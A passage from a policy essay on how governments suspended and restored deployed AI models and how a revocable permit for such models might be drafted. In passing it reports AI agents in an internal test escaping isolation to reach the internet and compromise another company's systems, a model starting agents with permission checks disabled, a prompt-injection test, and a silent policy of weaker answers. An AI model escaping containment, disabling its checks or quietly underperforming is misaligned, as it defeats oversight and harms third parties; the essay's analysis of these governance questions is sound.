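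The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. The company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which makes the restored service slightly worse for some programmers.

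A 99% figure is less reassuring for software than for a car, because an attacker can easily keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It has not published how many attempts it tested or how much more often the classifier blocks harmless requests. A regulator that followed the practice recommended above for driverless cars would ask for both numbers.

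The department also wanted promises about the future. In the letter of 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick listed three commitments that Anthropic had made:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- to report malicious activity to the government

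He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. This resembles probation, but without a stated length or a defined trigger. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the letter guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal before the controls return.

It is unclear whether the new classifier or the new commitments mattered more. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not determine what had changed officials' minds. Lutnick's later comments suggest that cooperation was important. In September he said the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

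### What remains secret

The public can read the order of 12 June only because Bloomberg obtained and published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon after the order that the government had not disclosed it. Amazon's report, the government's evaluation, the full list of approved organisations and the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are still not public. Nor is the federal framework for testing new models, which the administration reportedly finished in August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

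Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A government shouldn't publish instructions for a jailbreak that still works, and the names of companies that defend power grids might interest an attacker. But neither concern explains why the conditions for return had to be secret. A judge or panel with security clearance could have reviewed Amazon's report within a few days, as the National Transportation Safety Board does with emergency orders against airlines. That would have protected the details and let Anthropic make its case to someone outside the department.

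### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its public release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Nobody alleged a particular jailbreak or any harm.

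OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems, but called the step the best route to a wider release within weeks. CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

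The request had no stated legal basis, and the two sides described it differently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, quoted a source as saying that the administration had given the company permission to proceed. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released the model without breaking any order. But the company was under pressure to comply, because it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models after that competitor refused a similar request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

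This restriction did less damage than the order against Anthropic because nobody lost a tool they were already using, and OpenAI's earlier models stayed available. That is a good reason for a regulator to raise its doubts before a release if it can. But an informal request gives a company nothing to appeal against, and it gives the public no way to know what CAISI tested or what result would have stopped the release.

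### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The dispute over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, concerned harm that anyone could see. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images without consent.

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to ensure their systems don't contain or help spread prohibited material, and it also summoned X to explain itself. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission blocked Grok the next day. It had sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January asking for effective safeguards, but the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abusive images. The commission considered this inadequate, with good reason, since a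 victim can report an image only after somebody has made it and she has found it.

Both blocks covered all of Grok, including uses such as answering questions and writing code, although the complaint concerned only images. An order to switch off the editing of photographs of real people would have fitted the problem better, but the regulators could instruct local internet providers far more easily than they could change a foreign company's software. A few days later, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A narrower restriction had evidently been possible, though X might not have introduced it so soon without the blocks and pressure from other governments.

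Malaysia unblocked Grok on 23 January, after 12 days, once the commission was satisfied that X had added the safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after 22 days, once X had described its measures in a letter. The ministry called the unblocking conditional and said it would check the measures and block Grok again if it found further violations. Neither regulator published a test for Grok to pass, such as a minimum refusal rate on a set of prohibited requests. Such a test would have been fairly easy to design for this fault, because officials could have typed in the requests themselves.

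### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea chose a milder measure against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular around the world in January 2025. On 31 January, the Personal Information Protection Commission asked the company how it handled personal data. The commission then found that the app was sending data to other companies and that its privacy policy fell short of Korean law. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to that law, and agreed to the commission's recommendation to suspend the app while making changes. From 6 p.m. on 15 February, nobody in South Korea could download the app from the official stores.

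People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. The commission only advised them not to enter personal information. Like suspending a medical device's approval, the measure stopped new supply but not existing use. It was easy to accept, but it left existing users exposed to the practice that had caused the concern.

In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had also sent their chatbot prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and stopped only on 10 April, almost eight weeks after the downloads ended. It revised its privacy policy and agreed to follow the commission's recommendations, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April. The suspension lasted 72 days, longer than in any of the other cases, probably because it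 did so little harm to DeepSeek and its users.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The oldest of these orders had the clearest conditions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a software bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, but the Garante had wider objections under European privacy law:

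- OpenAI had not told people how it used their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days what it was doing about these problems. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI closed the service in Italy. As with Fable 5, an order that limited one activity ended all use of the service there. But OpenAI could tell roughly where its users were, so people in other countries kept their access.

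OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, within a week of the order, and the authority issued written requirements on 11 April. By 30 April, OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, choose an acceptable legal basis and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data deleted if correction was technically impossible. Users had to confirm their age before entering the service. OpenAI had until 31 May to submit a plan for a system to verify users' ages, and until 30 September to put it in place.

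ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it closed. The Garante could allow this before every problem was solved because it had required some changes before reopening and left others for later. The conditions did little to make the model's statements about people more accurate, and they allowed an age check that relied on children's honesty and so would stop few of them. But OpenAI knew what it had to do, and the public could check much of its compliance by opening the site.

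### How the cases compare

| Case | Legal basis | What stopped | How long | Chance to respond | Conditions for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Export controls | Both models, for all users worldwide | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for Mythos 5's first approved users | A request to pause beforehand; talks afterwards; no hearing | None published in advance; three general commitments reported afterwards |
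| GPT-5.6, United States, 2026 | None stated | Public release; selected partners had access | 13 days | Private talks | None published |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Rules on prohibited online content | Grok, within Indonesia | 22 days | X summoned when the block began | Effective safeguards, without a published test |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications regulator's powers over online content | Grok, within Malaysia | 12 days | Two formal notices beforehand | Effective safeguards, without a published test |
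| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy law; the company agreed | New downloads of the app | 72 days | Questions beforehand, then agreement | Compliance with privacy law |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy law | ChatGPT, within Italy | 28 days | Meeting within a week; right to go to court | A detailed public list with deadlines |

The order against Anthropic is closest to a permit suspension in legal form, because it made operation depend on a licence that the company didn't have. The Italian order is much closer in procedure. The Garante stopped the service at once, gave its reasons and heard the company soon afterwards. Within two weeks it also published the conditions for the service's return, which California's rules don't require.

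The Commerce Department did none of this in public. It named a category of risk without giving the facts behind it, held no hearing and left Anthropic to learn the conditions through negotiation. The GPT-5.6 request had no formal ground. South Korea also relied on a company's agreement, but its commission announced the measure, gave its reasons and later published its findings, which shows that an informal suspension can still be public. The Grok blocks fall between these cases. They had clear grounds and, in Malaysia, proper warning, but the standard for restoring access was vague.

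National security explains part of the difference, since a regulator can discuss a privacy notice more openly than a jailbreak. But the department could still have told Anthropic on 12 June that Fable 5 would return once it blocked the reported technique and CAISI confirmed the fix. Anthropic's engineers would then have known what to build, and nobody would have had to publish the jailbreak.

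## Legal powers over deployed models, in force and proposed

Most of the governments in those cases relied on laws on other subjects, such as exports or personal data. The European Union has a law written for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent, although a bill before the House of Representatives would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that threatens a catastrophe.

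### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without a permit or prior approval, even if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

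Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Independent scientists who advise the office can prompt an investigation by warning it of a specific danger. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it, so it depends less on the company's own account than the California DMV does.

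Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is the harshest measure, but Article 93 subjects it only to the vaguer general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawing a model as for repairing it. The Act should have made this explicit.

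The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. It can also accept a company's commitments to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and close the case. The AI Act has no specific procedure for bringing back a withdrawn model, and it doesn't require the Commission to state in advance what the company would have to show.

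These measures are formally requests under Article 93, but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The maximum fine for refusing to withdraw a dangerous model is the same as for withholding documents, even in an inquiry into a safe model.

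Companies that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not its own powers over general-purpose models. Those powers are new, so companies have little basis for predicting how much evidence the Commission will want before it asks them to withdraw a model.

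### Federal powers in the United States

The two main parts of President Trump's June 2026 executive order, according to Just Security, are a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software flaws and a framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Both are voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* quotes the order as ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that such a requirement would have needed authority from Congress, so the president probably couldn't have created one alone.

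Conner nevertheless concludes in Lawfare that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. It cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6 as evidence that nominally voluntary testing was really mandatory preapproval.

They are right about the pressure on companies. But a company with an actual licence would know which conditions it had to meet, and could normally appeal if it lost the licence. The government has still not published its testing framework, leaving American developers with many of the burdens of a licensing system but without these protections.

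The Federal Trade Commission has a narrower power, over unfair and deceptive business practices. In a 2021 settlement, it made the company behind the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms developed from users' pictures. A similar order could remove a model built by deceiving people, but it would be much harder to use against a company that was honest about a model with a dangerous ability.

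### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said companies would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. The maximum is $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require a permit or let any official suspend a model, so a company could publish a weak framework, follow it and release a dangerous model without breaking this law.

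An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so the "unreasonable risk" standard that California uses to decide whether a robotaxi may carry passengers does not apply to the release of general-purpose models.

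New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models. Congress may override much of all three laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a June draft of a federal bill could do so, and the resulting bill has the same aim.

### Proposals to license models

Researchers were proposing permits for models several years before any of these measures. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered licences as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. A developer would need a licence to deploy a highly capable model, and perhaps to train one, and would keep the licence only while it met the standards. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release. If they are right, a regulator can't rely entirely on what it knew when it approved the model.

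*Certified Safe* (2024) works out such a scheme in much more detail, based on how the FAA certifies aircraft. The process has four main steps:

- Before training, the regulator checks the company's security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do, then authorises the training.
- During training, the regulator lists the safety requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to test each one.
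- After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
- If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets the conditions for lawful use and the safety measures the company must maintain.

The deployment card could do for a model some of what an operational design domain does for a robotaxi. The middle steps are the difficult ones, because nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a general-purpose model safe to release, or a reliable experiment to test each one. *Certified Safe* lists both among its five main challenges.

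It also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and predates a January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. American aviation is still very safe, but the MAX shows that even an experienced regulator can approve dangerous software.

Congress has considered a requirement closer to a permit. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that would have made developers of the largest models join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

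### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill now before the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside evaluator, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would not license models themselves.

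The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If criminals used a model in 40 separate attacks that each caused $100 million in damage, the total would be $4 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

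The bill is much less demanding about timing than about severity. A catastrophic risk counts as imminent if it is "present or impending", so a risk that exists today could qualify even if the disaster might be years away. California's "imminent hazard" standard for driverless cars requires that the harm be likely soon, but a severe injury to one person is enough.

The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would then work as follows:

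| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order |
| The department holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| The provisional order lapses if nothing replaces it | 45 days after the developer receives it, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is earlier |
| A final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days |
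| The Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days after receiving it |

The proposed procedure would be a large improvement on how the Commerce Department treated Anthropic in June. Each order would have to state its reason, the criteria for lifting it, and any repair that could remove the danger. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary could also restrict a model for particular users or purposes, or until it had a specified safeguard, so that everyone would not have to lose the whole service because of one dangerous ability.

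"Adequate evidence" is probably a low standard. In federal contracting, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than showing that a claim is more likely true than not. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, so the department would judge its own order, as the California DMV does.

A more serious weakness is that courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a constitutional challenge to the law itself. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, an ordinary court challenge might never take place. The hearing might also be slow. If Anthropic had requested one on 12 June, the department would have had until 12 July to decide, and both models were back by then.

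The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not limit restrictions made on other grounds. Lutnick reportedly justified the June order by the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a later secretary could give the same reason to avoid the bill's deadlines and hearing.

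### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft's thresholds for harm are also 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But the Commerce Department would need a federal court to issue an order, and would have to persuade the court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent.

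The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the model's evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That criticism of the drafting is fair, but a judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since it would be the whole basis of the government's case.

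Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) countered that a mistake with an advanced model could be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case. A court can issue a temporary order under the workplace law without first hearing the employer, but the order lasts at most five days.

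Going to court first need not be slow, because a judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the government has its evidence ready. Getting that evidence is the difficult part. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developer. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If the only outsiders with access to a model have a reason to be lenient with its developer, the department may have little evidence to show a judge.

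Four months earlier, Anthropic had published a framework calling for legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). The framework also listed licensing evaluators as a function Congress might take on (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill is weaker on evaluators, though Hashim considers its provisions on company security and escaped models better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state laws and to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators.

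Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls, but Stanciuc reports that it would stop any other agency from suspending a model. Both can be true if the draft bars other agencies only from suspending models for catastrophic risk. The government could then avoid the court by giving a different reason for the suspension, much as it could avoid the procedure in the FRONTIER Act.

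| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | The Commission must give its grounds; no fixed standard | No specific procedure |
| US export controls | A national security or military-intelligence risk | Commerce Department | No public showing | A licence, or the department withdraws the order |
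| SB 53 | None | Nobody can suspend a model | None | None needed |
| *Certified Safe* | The model has not met the regulator's requirements | A federal regulator | The company, before release | The company satisfies the requirements |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | The Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | Criteria in the order; an answer within 14 days |
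| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe | Federal court | The Commerce Department, without deference | Presumably a request to the court |

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill, which her sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

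### Capture, politics and expertise

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and tests that a startup can't. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) makes a more careful version of this argument. It warns that a rule meant to make AI safer can conflict with other aims, such as competition, and that regulators may lack the technical and institutional capacity to manage licensing.

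Congress could protect startups by regulating only the largest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would need an outside evaluator only if it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. These thresholds would spare small companies the cost but would not reduce the influence of large ones. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is understandable because those companies have so much of the expertise. With so few outside experts, a regulator would also find it hard to write standards without the companies' help.

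Politicians might also misuse a licence. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that controls a developer's access to revenue can demand concessions, including limits on what a model may discuss. China's rules lend this concern some support. Since August 2023, they have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public. They also require the chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values".

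American officials shut down Fable 5 without a licensing law. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who oppose heavy regulation, called that intervention arbitrary and unexplained (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). A statute that lists the permitted grounds and requires written reasons would leave less room for such interventions. But it would work only if someone outside the president's control could enforce it, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the first 45 days almost entirely to a political appointee. The bill would also require the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though Congress would receive a copy of provisional orders within three days.

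Officials may also know too little to make good decisions. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, as saying that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system". The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI security, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office.

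Lack of expertise is a reason to fund the regulator properly, but money may not solve the whole problem. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that approval before release fits advanced AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define because a model changes and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms, and the risks can spread from one actor to another. They thought better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could reduce these problems.

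These objections are much stronger against approval before release than against a power to suspend, because approving a model means judging that it is safe enough across everything people might do with it, while suspending one takes evidence of a single serious danger. Carpenter's work on drugs also suggests a risk in the deadlines recommended above for driverless cars. In a 2008 study, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Without enough staff, a regulator that must answer within 14 days may release a dangerous model or refuse by default.

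### Free speech

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone can hear it. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called an AI bill proposed by the Center for AI Policy an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *RTFB*).

Courts haven't settled whether running a model counts as speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), in which a mathematician wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. A developer that publishes research or source code has a stronger claim to protection than one that sells access to a model. The purpose of the licence also matters, since a rule against helping people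 break into hospital networks is easier to defend than one about which political opinions a chatbot may express.

The Supreme Court has allowed some licensing even of speech, with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected, and that any ban before the court decides must be brief. Anthropic's draft would fit these requirements fairly well, because the government would have to go to court before it could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a provisional order could last 45 days without ordinary court review. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a judge review provisional orders within days.

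### The cost of waiting for harm

*Certified Safe* begins with a well-known example of what can happen when drugs are sold without prior approval. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them.

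The FDA's legal position in 1937 was a lot like the Commerce Department's in June 2026. No law prohibited the sale of a poisonous medicine, so the agency seized the product for misbranding. It was sold as an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no grounds to seize it. A government without a suitable law may still be able to act, but it has to rely on a legal argument that has little to do with the danger.

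The case for approval is weaker for AI than for drugs in one respect. The FDA can ask for trials that test whether a drug poisons people, but no comparable test exists for most of the ways a general-purpose model might cause a catastrophe. Approval also delays useful products. Chilson and Thierer expect companies to hold back new models if the government can withdraw them without explanation, and some of those models would help people find and repair software flaws.

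A power to suspend models after release would cause much less delay than licensing them beforehand, and Congress could create it without first agreeing on what makes a model safe. But suspension could come too late for the first people harmed. For dangers that could kill many people before anyone noticed, such as help with a biological weapon, there is a good argument for also requiring specific tests before release. For most other risks, the evidence so far better supports a clear power to suspend than a licence for every advanced model.

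## Drafting a revocable permit for a general-purpose model

Even a law that only lets officials suspend models needs rules on what they may suspend, for what reasons and on what evidence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when operation could resume. California's robotaxi permit covers most of these points, so it is a useful template, but several parts would have to be redesigned for a model.

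### What the permit would cover

A permit could attach to the company, the model, one version of the model or a particular use. The model is a poor choice, though it seems the natural one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two products, like their predecessors, have identical trained parameters but different safeguards. A regulator that licensed the parameters would therefore have to treat both products alike.

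Fable also routes some requests to older models. In one test of whether hidden instructions could hijack a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. A permit that applied only to Fable 5.1's parameters would not have covered any of the weaknesses this test found.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating the company instead of the model, partly because future models may keep learning while people use them. A company permit suits duties that cover everything a developer does, such as protecting its models from theft and reporting honestly. But if it were the only permit, a regulator would have to stop all of a company's products to stop one. A permit for each use would be too narrow, since developers often don't know what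 their customers have built.

The best arrangement is probably one permit for the company, with a separate entry for each product. Each entry would record the trained parameters, the safeguards, any fallback models, the tools the product can use and who may have access. The regulator could then suspend one entry and leave the others in force, much as the California DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars but let the company keep testing with safety drivers.

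The permit should also cover some use inside the company. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart in an internal security test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Perez reports that 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A permit that began at public release would not have covered that test. It also would not cover the unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

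Requiring approval for every internal experiment would slow research, including research on safety. The company permit could instead set standing conditions for internal agents that have internet access, passwords or the power to start other agents. The company would have to isolate and monitor these agents and test its means of stopping them. Developers have already done some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most internal use of its advanced agents. OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar.

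*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company may have a constitutional right to a hearing if the government revokes its permit, so the permit should state that permission to test a model internally gives no right to release it.

### A substitute for the operational design domain

A robotaxi's permit limits where, when and how fast it drives. The nearest equivalent for a model is a list of what it may do, for whom and with which tools. Anthropic has published something similar for cybersecurity, sorting requests to Fable 5 into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual use", and benign uses. Dual-use work can help either an attacker or a defender. The first two rows below adapt Anthropic's categories, and the other two are invented.

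| Activity | Open to everyone | Open to vetted users | Closed to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Debugging and repairing known flaws | Testing an organisation's defences with its consent | Writing ransomware |
| Biology | Explaining laboratory results or school biology | Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Helping to make a weapon |
| Agents | Editing files the user has chosen | Acting across a company's systems without approval at each step | Switching off their own permission checks |
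| Advice | General medical or legal information | Recommendations on individual patients in a hospital | Coaching someone to commit a serious crime |

These limits are much less exact than a robotaxi's. A car can detect whether it is on a freeway, but a filter has to infer a user's intent, and harmless work can look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom. The permit should therefore cap both the share of dangerous requests each filter lets through and the share of harmless requests it blocks.

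A cybersecurity test may be lawful or criminal depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. The filter can't determine this from the request alone, so the company has to check who the user is. Under the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls. A permit could require such checks, though they favour established laboratories over independent researchers who may be just as trustworthy.

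A permit for an agent should limit the agent's actions as well as the requests it accepts, because an agent may take a dangerous step that nobody asked for. Through monitoring, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started other agents with their permission checks disabled. The permit should require that software outside the model enforce those checks.

### Which changes would need fresh permission

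California requires new permission for changes such as a new type of road, but not for new driving software. A permit for a model would have to cover software, since there is little else to change. But developers change it constantly, and many updates repair faults. A reasonable rule would require permission only for changes that increase what the public, or the model itself, can do:

- new trained parameters that score much higher on tests of dangerous abilities
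- a safeguard that blocks less than before
- new tools, or more freedom to act without approval
- wider access, such as opening a vetted product to the public or letting customers retrain it

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%. The public could then use much more of Fable's biological knowledge, but a permit required only for new models would not have covered this change. An approved change control plan, like those for medical devices, could allow such an update without a new application if the filter still blocked nearly all the dangerous requests in a secret test.

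Training compute would be a simpler but worse trigger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly every major AI law, in force or in draft, is based on the idea that new abilities come mainly from initial training, when developers increasingly find them elsewhere. Outsiders also find new abilities. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that lets users send many more requests per hour, which makes other people's autonomous agents practical for the first time, and criminals start using them. The regulator should therefore retest a model every year even if its developer has changed nothing.

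A company could tighten a safeguard without permission, but it should have to tell the regulator. Fable 5 launched with a policy of giving less effective answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about developing advanced AI models. Willison (2026) reported two days later that Anthropic had apologised and would make the limit visible. A hidden limit could mislead a regulator's testers as well as customers, because the weakened answers would look like the best the model could do.

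### Grounds for acting

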